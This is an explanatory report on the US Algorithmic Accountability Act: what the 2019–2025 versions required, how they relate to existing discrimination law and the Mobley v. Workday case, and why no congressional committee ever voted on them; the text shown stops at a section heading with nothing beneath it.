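# Why US algorithmic accountability bills stalled in Congress, and what that predicts for frontier AI legislation

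## What problem were the bills meant to solve, and how does a bill die in Congress?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a proposed United States law that would make large companies study the software they use for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, and correct the problems they find. Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, all Democrats, introduced it in April 2019 and reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. No congressional committee has voted on it. Members of Congress are now proposing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the bill's history offers some evidence of how such proposals fare.

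### The software and the cases behind the bill

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or substantially informs one that a human makes. For example, an employer with thousands of applications for a job can buy software that reads each résumé and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter who starts at the top of the list may never reach the bottom. Workday sells human-resources software with features of this general kind. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three of them: Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch brings up past applicants for recruiters to reconsider.

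A lender's credit model does a similar job. Engineers give it records of past loans, including the borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories, and who defaulted. The model then estimates how likely a new applicant is to default. The lender rejects applicants whose estimated risk is above a cut-off, and often charges a higher interest rate to those just below it.

Neither system needs to know anyone's race or sex to treat groups unequally. If a company mostly hired men in the past, a model trained on its past hires can favor whatever those men's résumés had in common. In a lending model, a ZIP code can serve as a proxy, or stand-in, for race. The legal scholars Kaminski and Selbst (2019) pointed out in *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech* that human choices affect every stage, because designers decide what data to train on, what question to ask and how to use the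 predictions.

The sponsors' announcement, *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2019), cited two cases. Reuters had reported in 2018 that Amazon shut down an automated recruiting tool that was biased against women. In the weeks before the bill appeared, the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the company let advertisers discriminate by race, religion and disability. Euronews (2019) mentioned a recent study in which Facebook's system steered housing and job ads toward particular groups even though the advertisers had not asked for it.

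The housing charge complicates the case for the bill, because a federal agency was already using a 1968 statute against a modern advertising system. The Amazon case supports the bill better, because no statute had obliged the company to look for the flaw, and the public heard of it only through reporters. Booker argued that algorithmic discrimination is harder to detect. Real estate agents had steered his parents away from certain New Jersey neighborhoods in 1969, and they could find that out and fight it, but a person who never sees a job ad or loan offer doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Wyden made the same case on the Senate floor, saying that companies and the government were doing "far too little" to find out whether their algorithms rested on biased assumptions (Congressional Record, 2019).

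### What the law already covered

Algorithms had no formal exemption from anti-discrimination law when Clarke said in the announcement that they should not have one. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects disabled people. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing sales, rentals and ads. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending and requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, either in the refusal or on request. All of these laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

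Some of this law covers unintentional discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose a screening tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths counts as evidence of disproportionate harm. Title VII then requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if it does, the applicants can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Disparate impact matters a great deal for software, which has no intentions to prove. The executive branch has retreated from the doctrine since 2025.

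The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would have written and enforced the bill's rules, can already act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A vendor deceives its customers, for example, if it advertises its hiring software as free of bias while knowing otherwise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offense under this broad standard, and it has no authority over banks.

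Enforcement under almost all of these laws begins only after somebody suspects harm, gathers the numbers and complains. The 1978 guidelines were a partial exception, because they directed employers to keep records of how their selection methods affected different groups. Another was bank supervision, where supervisors expected banks to check that their models worked. But no general federal statute required a company to test a decision system for discrimination before anyone had shown that it did damage. The bill proposed to fill this gap with impact assessments, in which a company would document how its system performs, whom it may harm and what was done about it.

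### How far a lawsuit gets without a new statute

The best test of the older laws is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, sent more than 100 applications to companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*). He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

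The first difficulty was that Workday was not the employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat the company as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that a 1964 law could apply to Workday, a software vendor, as the employers' "agent", because the employers had plausibly handed over their traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

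In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, a group suit that people must choose to join. The legal standard at that stage is low, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday has continued to dispute the claim's legal basis. HR Dive reported that in January 2026 the company argued that the age statute doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, a position that two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken. The age claim was still in the case in November.

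In June 2026, Lin widened the case by ruling that Workday could be liable under California law even for screening people outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported.

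In the latest filings, dated November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse class status to what it says could be millions of applicants and to break up the age collective. It calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

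These are a defendant's arguments, and the court has made no finding on them. But one detail in Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings is directly relevant to the bill. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained in the suit does not include it. More than three years into an age discrimination case, the applicants may still lack the basic comparison between older and younger people. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. It may well do so, but no general federal statute requires it to run such tests or give the results to a regulator.

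Suits like this one are also rare, even though more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited by Claims Journal. Experts say this is because many applicants do not know that software screened them and because suing over new technology is complicated.

The case illustrates two legal terms that were central to much of the later fighting. One is the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking a law instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Mobley could go to court because the employment statutes contain one. The FTC's governing statute does not, so a consumer who thinks a company has acted unfairly can only complain to the agency. Businesses tend to fear private suits more than regulators because 15,000 people can join a single suit.

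Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. A federal "floor" overrides only weaker state rules, while a "ceiling" also overrides stronger ones. Federal job discrimination law is broadly a floor, so Mobley's side can add California claims to the federal ones. If Congress had written it as a ceiling, any stronger California protection would be void.

### From introduction to expiry

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject, often immediately. The Senate version of the 2019 bill, for example, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Wyden introduced it. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides what happens next. The chair can schedule a hearing, send the bill to a subcommittee for initial review, or put it up for markup, the meeting at which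 members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Usually the chair does nothing, which requires no vote or explanation.

A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority's leaders control the schedule, and a simple majority passes a bill. In the Senate, a single member can block quick passage by objecting, and opponents can then filibuster, prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The main way around the filibuster is budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that needs only a simple majority.

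Both chambers must pass the same text. If their versions differ, negotiators work out a common one and each chamber votes again. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Any bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The 2025 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act will expire on January 3, 2027.

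### How many bills survive

In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions (which can also become law). That total combines the yearly counts in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). Of these measures, 274 became law, or about 1.7%. Legis1, which tracks legislation, calls it the least productive Congress in modern American history, so the usual rate is somewhat higher. The previous Congress enacted 365 laws, by the count in Washington State University's *Congress has been historically unproductive. How did we get here?*. According to Brooklyn Law School's *Federal Legislative History Research*, the share is under 3% in any Congress.

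Most bills that die do so early, before a committee reports them (sends them on to the full chamber). According to the same official tallies, Senate committees reported 547 of the 5,646 bills that senators introduced in the 118th Congress, or roughly one in ten. House committees reported 831 of 10,556 House bills, or roughly one in thirteen.

Bills that get further do much better, though often not under their own names. The political scientists Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the 550 or so Senate bills in each Congress that got past the committee stage:

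| Fate of Senate bills that got past committee | 2017–2019 | 2019–2021 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law on their own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate, never became law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

A bill listed as dead may have most of its text in force (second row), because Congress increasingly makes law by folding many proposals into a few large packages, such as the yearly defense authorization or a spending bill. Volden and Wiseman found that 56% to 61% of the House bills that reached the Senate died there without any action. Very few cleared a Senate committee and then died on the floor (24 in the last of the three Congresses). The Algorithmic Accountability Act never reached the floor, so the filibuster cannot have stopped it directly, though a committee chair may see little point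 in marking up a bill that has no route to 60 votes.

Four failures in a row are weak evidence that Congress was unusually hostile to this bill. If a Senate bill has a one-in-ten chance of leaving committee each time it is introduced, it will fail four times in a row about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Real attempts are not independent, because the same sponsors keep taking the same idea to many of the same colleagues, so long runs of failure should be even more common.

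Sponsors also vary widely around the average. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, rated members by how far their bills advanced and how substantial those bills were, with 1.0 as the average in each chamber. House members in the majority party averaged 1.44 and those in the minority 0.55. The gap was narrower in the Senate, at 1.11 to 0.88. Support from the other party helps even members of the majority. The highest-scoring Senate Democrat, Gary Peters of Michigan, chaired a committee and saw 15 of his bills become law in that Congress. Apart from measures naming post offices, every one had a Republican cosponsor.

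## What did the Algorithmic Accountability Act require, and how did it change from 2019 to 2025?

Every version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have left the detailed rules to the FTC, and companies would have had no obligations until those rules took effect. The versions differ mainly in which systems a company would have had to study and who else would have learned the results, with the biggest changes coming in 2022.

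### The 2019 version

As Wyden introduced it, the Senate bill would have required companies to carry out two kinds of study, which its official title called "automated decision system impact assessments and data protection impact assessments". It applied to any company that averaged more than $50 million a year in receipts over three years or held personal information on more than one million people or devices, and to any company that such a business owned or controlled. Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who are not their customers, were covered at any size.

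The duties applied only to "high-risk" systems. A decision system qualified if it posed a significant risk to privacy, or a significant risk of producing inaccurate, biased or discriminatory decisions. It also qualified if it evaluated people extensively, for example by predicting their work performance or health, in ways that significantly affected them. Systems that used sensitive information about many people, such as their race, religion or criminal convictions, also counted, as did systems that monitored a large public place. The FTC could add further criteria. The test for biased decisions was somewhat circular, because a company had to judge the risk of bias before doing the study meant to measure it.

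The impact assessment had to describe the system's design, training data and purpose, weigh its benefits against its costs, estimate its risks and explain how the company would reduce them. The data protection assessment covered how well a database or other information system protected personal information, even if the system made no decisions. Companies had to assess new high-risk systems before using them and existing ones as often as the FTC required. They could cover several similar systems in one assessment.

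A company then had to address the results reasonably and in a timely manner, but it did not have to publish them or send them to the FTC. The agency would therefore have seen most assessments only by opening an investigation.

### The 2022 rewrite

The sponsors consulted experts and advocacy groups before introducing a new version of the bill (Tech Brew, *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back*, 2022). They introduced it in both chambers on February 3, 2022 (Privacy World, 2022), and kept almost all of its wording in the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*.

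The rewrite replaced the high-risk tests with a test of whether a decision is critical, meaning that it has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to certain services and opportunities, or on the cost, terms or availability of those services and opportunities. The list covers education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services. The FTC could add others with comparable effects.

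From 2022 the bill applied to systems used for critical decisions, such as hiring, instead of high-risk systems. This made it easier to apply, since an employer knows that it hires people even if it doesn't know whether its software is biased. The change also narrowed the bill. The 2019 version could have covered a store that scanned thousands of shoppers' faces, but later versions covered the scanning only if the store used it for a critical decision.

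Some cases remained unclear. Facebook's ad software, for example, affected who saw a job ad but did not decide who got the job. Whether that counted as a decision about "access to" employment would depend on a definition the bill left to the FTC.

The bill defines an automated decision system broadly, as any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result serves as a basis for a decision. A spreadsheet that scores applicants would qualify. An "augmented critical decision process" is the whole procedure in which a company uses such a system to make a critical decision. In hiring, the system is the software that ranks résumés, while the process also includes the recruiter who reads the ranking and decides whom to call.

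A company that runs such a process falls under the bill if it passes any of three size tests:

- more than $50 million in average annual receipts;
- more than $250 million in equity value, which catches startups that investors value highly but that earn little so far;
- identifying information on more than one million people, households or devices, if the company uses it to develop or run decision systems. (In 2019, merely holding that much information was enough.)

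The rewrite also added a lower size threshold for vendors. A company with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity falls under the bill if it sells a system that it built for large companies to use in critical decisions, or that it reasonably expects them to use that way. The dollar amounts rise with inflation, and a company that shrinks below them stays covered for three years.

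An impact assessment became a continuing duty with thirteen tasks. Among other things, a company must:

- compare the new process with the one it replaces, including the old one's known failures;
- consult employees and outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups, and explain why it rejected any of their recommendations;
- test the system's performance before and after launch, state what it counts as success, and explain any test it skipped;
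- check whether performance differs by race, sex, age, disability, religion, income or several other characteristics, if it has that information or can estimate it;
- document where its data came from, whether people consented to its use, and how well it represents the population;
- test for privacy and security risks, a task that took over some of the work of the separate 2019 data protection assessment;
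- examine whether people receive notice and can opt out or contest a decision;
- identify likely harms, record what it did about them, and justify any that it left in place.

The bill requires all of this only "to the extent possible". A company that cannot complete a task must record why, and the bill lists some acceptable reasons, such as demographic data being too sensitive to collect. *Algorithmic Accountability of 2022 Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary from Senator Baldwin's office, adds that the FTC would consider the administrative burden on companies and on itself, and could tailor the requirements to different kinds of decision.

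The most important addition was a reporting requirement. A company would have to send the FTC a summary report before launching a new system or process, and another every year while it remained in use. The report would include test results, any differences the company found between groups, and the harms it identified, but the company would keep the full assessment. The FTC would use the reports to build a searchable public repository, updated every quarter, and to publish a yearly report on general trends.

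To handle the work, the bill creates a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC with at least 50 staff and allows the agency's chair to hire 25 more people for enforcement. It authorizes whatever sums are necessary, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a spending bill.

The bill would also expand the FTC's enforcement and rulemaking powers. A violation would count as breaking an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency could seek civil penalties even for a first offense if the company broke the rule knowingly, up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. The FTC could write the new rules through the ordinary procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version, instead of the slower process that Congress imposed in 1975 for most of the FTC's consumer protection rules.

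State attorneys general could also enforce the law by suing in federal court on behalf of their states' residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and the agency could join the case.

### What changed in 2023 and 2025

The Senate bill changed very little between 2023 and 2025. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, as Wyden introduced it, repeats the 2023 bill's duties, deadlines and enforcement powers. It also repeats the final clause, under which nothing in the Act preempts any "State, tribal, city, or local law, regulation, or ordinance". The 2019 bill did not preempt state law either.

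The House bill changed more. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) calls Wyden's Senate bill the companion to the House bill, but their official titles differ. The Senate bill's record refers to impact assessments of "automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes", and the House bill's to assessments of "certain algorithms".

Besides having a different title, the House text replaces both of the Senate's terms with one, "covered algorithm", according to Congress Docket's section-by-section summary, *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*. A covered algorithm is a process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques to make a decision, help a person make one, rank information or create a product. Clarke used a very similar definition in her *Artificial Intelligence Civil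 Rights Act of 2025*, so she may have been aligning her two bills.

The new term could change the outcome in some cases. If a lender scores applicants with a table that gives points for income and years in the same job, the Senate bill covers the table because it uses computation, but the House bill might not, because a points table is hardly similar to machine learning. But the House definition mentions ranking information, so it fits software that steers job ads better than the Senate's wording does. The House term also seems to put less weight on the people who work with the software, since it has no equivalent of the wider decision process.

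The two bills are otherwise much alike. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511* says the House version has the same size tests, timetable, FTC staffing and protection for state law.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | S. 1108, H.R. 2231 | S. 3572, H.R. 6580 | S. 2892, H.R. 5628 | S. 2164, H.R. 5511 |
| What companies must assess | "High-risk" decision systems and information systems | Systems and processes for critical decisions | Same as 2022 | Same in the Senate; "covered algorithms" in the House |
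| Main size tests | $50 million in receipts, or data on 1 million people or devices | $50 million in receipts, $250 million in equity, or use of data on 1 million people, households or devices | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 |
| Lower tier for vendors | None | $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 |
| Reports to the FTC | None | Before launch and every year | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 |
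| What the public sees | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Part of each summary report, in a repository | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 |
| New FTC staff | None | At least 50, plus 25 for enforcement | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 |
| State law | Stays in force | Stays in force | Stays in force | Stays in force |

### A lender and its vendor under the 2025 bill

Suppose an online lender with average receipts of $60 million a year buys a machine-learning tool to score applicants, so that it can stop relying on its loan officers' judgment. The tool's vendor has receipts of $6 million. The lender is not a bank, so it falls within the FTC's jurisdiction.

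The Senate bill covers both companies. The lender passes the $50 million test and would use software to decide who gets a loan. The vendor passes the $5 million test and sells a tool that it expects large lenders to use. If all its customers were too small for the bill to cover, the bill would not require anything of the vendor. To remove any doubt, the lender must tell the vendor that it is itself a covered company.

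Neither would have to comply soon, because the FTC would have two years to write its rules, which would take effect two years after that. If the bill had become law on June 25, 2025, the day Wyden introduced it, and the FTC had taken the full two years, the duties would begin in June 2029. The public repository would open by late December of that year.

After that, the vendor would have to assess the tool and send the FTC a summary report before putting it on the market, because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes offering a product for sale. The lender would have to assess its whole approval process before switching to the tool. It would compare the tool with its loan officers' record, ask the vendor about the training data, test the scores against past loans and consult people such as consumer advocates. Then it would file its own report. Both companies would keep testing the tool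 and file a report every year. If the lender dropped the tool in 2033, it would have to keep its records until 2036.

Checking for racial differences would be awkward because federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race on non-mortgage loans. The bill lets companies estimate characteristics such as race from proxies, including ZIP codes. Suppose the lender uses such estimates and finds that the tool approves about 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7.

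The bill sets no threshold for that ratio and does not specify whether approval rates are the right measure. The tool could predict defaults equally well for both groups and still approve their applications at different rates, for instance because their average incomes differ. Unless the FTC's rules specified a measure, the lender could choose one, as long as it described its method.

If the gap is a likely "material negative impact", the lender must attempt to eliminate or reduce it in a timely manner. It could remove a variable that closely tracks race, ask the vendor to retrain the model, or return the decisions to its loan officers. If part of the gap remains, the bill calls for a written justification that identifies a non-discriminatory, compelling interest and explains why the lender could not serve it another way. The lender might write that every alternative it tried led to far more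 defaults.

The vendor's responsibility is less clear. The vendor must look for likely harms and consider restricting how customers use the tool. But the duty to reduce harm refers to harm from a decision process, and the lender runs that process. No clause requires the lender to tell the vendor what it found.

The FTC would see a good deal of this, and the public very little:

| Information about the scoring tool | Goes to the FTC | Required in the public repository |
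|---|---|---|
| The full impact assessment | No | No |
| The difference in results between groups | Yes | No |
| Likely harms and what the lender did about them | Yes | No |
| Where the data came from | Yes | Yes, where possible |
| Which kinds of metrics the lender uses | Yes | Yes, where possible |
| How an applicant can contest a decision | Yes, if there is a way | A link, if there is one |

The Senate text requires the FTC to publish only a "limited subset" of the companies' reports, although Legisletter describes the reports as public. The agency could publish more, but it would have to consider the commercial risk to the companies. It could also demand the full assessment in an investigation, because the bill leaves its other powers intact.

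The lender would break the law if it skipped the assessment, failed to report or did not try to reduce the harm. If it reported the gap and tried seriously but failed to close it, it would probably have complied. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still determine whether the gap itself was illegal.

### What the bill leaves out

No version requires a system to meet a fairness threshold or get approval before use. The lender must file its first report before launch, but it can launch without waiting for a reply, and the bill gives the FTC no licensing power.

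The bill also gives applicants few rights. As Legisletter points out, a company must assess whether people can opt out or appeal, but it need not let them do either. It must also assess whether people are notified, but it need not notify them, so a rejected borrower might never learn that software was involved. The bill creates no private right of action, so Derek Mobley could not have sued Workday under it, though his lawyers could have asked the court for any assessments the law had required the company to write. Even those might not have compared applicants by age, because companies have to compare groups only where they have the information.

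The bill also leaves out banks, government agencies and most nonprofits, because the FTC has no jurisdiction over them. That excludes many of the country's biggest lenders, most universities and many hospitals. Some of their vendors might still be covered, because the vendor tier depends on the customer's size and use of software, and the bill does not clearly limit that tier to customers the FTC can regulate.

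The same tier could cover developers of general-purpose AI models. If a developer sold access to its model and reasonably expected large employers to rank applicants with it, the developer would plausibly be a vendor under the Senate text. It would then have to study how the model affected those applicants. But no version of the bill has rules on the computing power used in training or requires tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

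## Why did no committee ever vote on the bill?

Members of Congress have introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act eight times, once in each chamber in each of four Congresses, and all eight bills stopped in committee. Four went to committees with Republican chairs, who had little reason to schedule a bill that no Republican supported. The other four went to committees with Democratic chairs, who did not schedule them either. The Democratic chairs seem to have mostly wanted support from both parties, judging by the bills they took up instead.

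### The record from 2019 to 2026

The Senate version always went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

| Bill | Sponsors | Majority in the chamber | Committee chair | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1108 | 2 Democrats | Republican | Roger Wicker (R) | April 10, 2019: to committee |
| H.R. 2231 | 32 Democrats | Democratic | Frank Pallone (D) | April 11, 2019: to subcommittee |
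| S. 3572 | 10 Democrats | Democratic, by the vice president's tie-breaking vote | Maria Cantwell (D) | February 3, 2022: to committee |
| H.R. 6580 | 40 Democrats | Democratic | Frank Pallone (D) | February 4, 2022: to subcommittee |
| S. 2892 | 12 Democrats | Democratic | Maria Cantwell (D) | September 21, 2023: to committee |
| H.R. 5628 | 16 Democrats | Republican | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R) | September 22, 2023: to subcommittee |
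| S. 2164 | 8 Democrats | Republican | Ted Cruz (R) | June 25, 2025: to committee |
| H.R. 5511 | 31 Democrats | Republican | Brett Guthrie (R) | September 19, 2025: to committee |

These totals include the lead sponsor. LegiScan's tracking page *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists all 32 House sponsors of the first bill, and its *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 40 for the second. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 39 for the second bill, also all Democrats. The official U.S. Congress entries for the 2023 House bill and the 2025 bills list no Republicans among the original sponsors.

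Most Democrats did not sign on either. House sponsorship peaked in 2022 at fewer than one in five Democrats, and Senate sponsorship peaked in 2023 at about one in four. In 2025, Gary Peters, Tammy Baldwin and Sheldon Whitehouse were still in office but no longer on the U.S. Congress list of sponsors. The lead sponsors may not have asked many colleagues, though adding a name to a bill takes a member very little effort.

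The Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2023) confirms that the 2022 Senate bill never came up for a vote. The committee held 24 business meetings in that Congress, and the bill was on none of the agendas. It also was not among the 74 bills before the committee that became law, in whole or in part, as part of other legislation. The legislative histories of the other versions end with their referral to committee. The 2025 bills had not advanced by late summer 2026.

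### What a chair controls

The rules in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Activity Report* (2025) gave the chair much of the control over when members met. In 2023 and 2024 the chair could cancel a regular monthly meeting after consulting the senior member of the minority, and could call extra meetings at will. Subcommittee chairs needed the chair's approval to set meeting dates. Clarke sat on the subcommittee that received her 2023 bill, but she could not put it on the agenda.

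Members can bypass a committee chair, though they rarely do. A majority of a House committee can call a meeting that the chair has refused to hold, and 218 House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition. Clarke's bill never had more than 40 sponsors.

The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins called this power to block "negative agenda control" in *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They argued that the majority party in the House holds together mainly by blocking floor votes on bills that most of its members oppose. Their evidence was that such bills almost never pass, while bills opposed by most of the minority pass regularly.

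Majority members outscore minority members on Volden and Wiseman's effectiveness scores by about 2.6 to 1 in the House and 1.3 to 1 in the Senate, but these ratios reflect this power only roughly. The scores cover everything a member introduced, and majority members also hold the chairs, so the ratios do not measure what would happen to any one bill if the House changed hands.

Chairs' control of the committee agenda is enough to explain why the four bills that went to Republican chairs never got a vote. For the other four, it only identifies who decided not to hold a vote, not why.

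### The test of 2021 and 2022

The bill got no markup in 2021 or 2022, even though Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, so Republican control of the committees cannot be the whole explanation. But Republicans still had considerable power over the Senate bill during those years.

The Senate was split 50-50 and its Commerce Committee 14-14, so a party-line committee vote on the bill would have tied. Under that Congress's power-sharing agreement, Democrats would then have needed a vote of the full Senate to bring the bill out of committee.

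They were willing to do this for nominees. The committee tied four times on nominations, including twice on Alvaro Bedoya's nomination to the FTC, and the Senate eventually confirmed him. But a nominee needs only a simple majority, while a bill would still have faced the filibuster after leaving committee.

Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, never scheduled a vote on her own privacy bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act. In May 2022 she scheduled one on her Consumer Protection Remedies Act, which would have restored the FTC's power to recover money for cheated consumers, but the committee never reported the bill. If the chair could not get her own FTC bill out of committee, another senator's bill to give the agency new powers probably had little chance.

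None of this applied in the House, where Democrats had a majority on Energy and Commerce and could have passed the bill on the floor without Republican votes. Pallone chaired the committee from 2019 through 2022, and versions of the bill were before it for more than two and a half of those four years.

Pallone may have seen no point in a bill that would die in the Senate. But House Democrats passed other bills with no route to 60 votes when they cared enough about them, including the For the People Act, a broad elections bill, in both 2019 and 2021. Energy and Commerce also marked up a party-line bill in September 2021, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Committee on Energy and Commerce (117th Congress)*. This was the Build Back Better Act, a spending package designed to avoid the filibuster through reconciliation. The committee's part included $1 billion for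 a new privacy bureau at the FTC. The Algorithmic Accountability Act could not easily have used reconciliation, which is for taxes and spending, because it mostly imposed duties on companies. Even so, Pallone had little to lose by holding a markup, and his decision not to suggests that the bill was a low priority.

Timing may partly explain why the 2022 version failed, since its sponsors introduced it 13 months into a 24-month Congress, in an election year. But the first House version had almost 21 months and got no further. A related bill, the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, also had more time, because Doris Matsui, a Democrat on Energy and Commerce, introduced it in May 2021. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2021) lists 12 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. The bill died in the same subcommittee as Clarke's.

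In the Senate in 2023 and 2024, Cantwell's side had 14 seats on the committee to the Republicans' 13, so it could have reported the bill if all 14 had agreed. The bill would then have needed 60 votes on the floor and, if it passed, the approval of a Republican House. The law firm Gibson Dunn cited both hurdles at the time in *Federal Policymakers' Recent Actions Seek to Regulate AI*, which called bipartisan support the key factor for AI bills in general.

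### Did the sponsors sit on the wrong committees?

Wyden and Booker did not belong to the Commerce Committee, so they could not question witnesses at its hearings, offer amendments at its markups or trade votes with its members. Wyden was the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes. A related bill of his went there in October 2019, but Republicans controlled that committee too.

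Having sponsors on the committee did not get the House bill any further than the Senate one. Clarke was vice chair of Energy and Commerce when she introduced the 2019 version, as Wyden pointed out on the Senate floor. In 2023 at least five of the committee's 23 Democrats sponsored her bill, and three of them sat on the subcommittee that received it. Democrats were in the minority by then, but Clarke's earlier versions had stopped at the same point under a Democratic chair.

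The Senate bill also had supporters on Commerce, the committee responsible for it. BillTrack50 (2022) lists three committee members, Baldwin, Ben Ray Luján and Brian Schatz, among the 2022 sponsors. Peters, who had a strong record of getting bills passed, joined them in 2023, but the bill still got no committee vote. Edward Markey, another committee member, had his own Democratic bill on algorithms, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2023) shows only a referral for it.

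Having an ordinary committee member as a sponsor was therefore not enough. Having the chair as a sponsor might have helped more, but the bill never did. Cantwell did not sponsor any version, and Pallone was not among the 32 House sponsors in 2019. Chairs often don't sponsor other members' bills, so this does not prove that they disliked this one.

### What the committees took up instead

Between the bill's introduction in February 2022 and the end of that year, the Senate Commerce Committee put 33 other bills on its agendas, on subjects including ocean shipping, right whales, volcanic ash and airport pollution. One meeting in March covered 12 bills, so the committee could have added another. Many of the 33 were narrow bills with supporters in both parties, which a committee can often approve in a few minutes. A bill to regulate how large companies across the economy make decisions would have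 taken far longer.

The Kids Online Safety Act is a closer comparison. It would have imposed binding duties on large technology companies, and senators introduced it less than two weeks after the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Its lead sponsors, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn, both sat on the committee. The committee never voted on Wyden's bill, but it approved theirs on July 27, 2022, together with a children's privacy bill. The Kids Online Safety Act did not become law in that Congress.

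Clarke's bill was before a House subcommittee that marked up eight other bills on June 23, 2022, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *117th Congress*. One was a horse-protection bill with 222 sponsors, more than half the House (TrackBill, 2021). Another was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a broad privacy bill with leading sponsors from both parties and its own requirement to assess algorithms.

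Pallone had helped write that privacy bill, so he was evidently willing to regulate algorithms. By the summer of 2022 he could pursue much of Clarke's goal together with Republicans, and a separate vote on her bill would have risked a partisan fight during the negotiations. This explains the second half of 2022 well, but it is a weaker explanation for 2019 and 2020, when the committee did not mark up a comprehensive privacy bill.

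Antitrust bills were probably a weaker competitor. The major technology antitrust bills of 2021 and 2022 went through the Judiciary committees, so they did not take markup time at Commerce or at Energy and Commerce. They could still have competed for floor time and advocates' attention.

### Did the sponsors expect it to pass?

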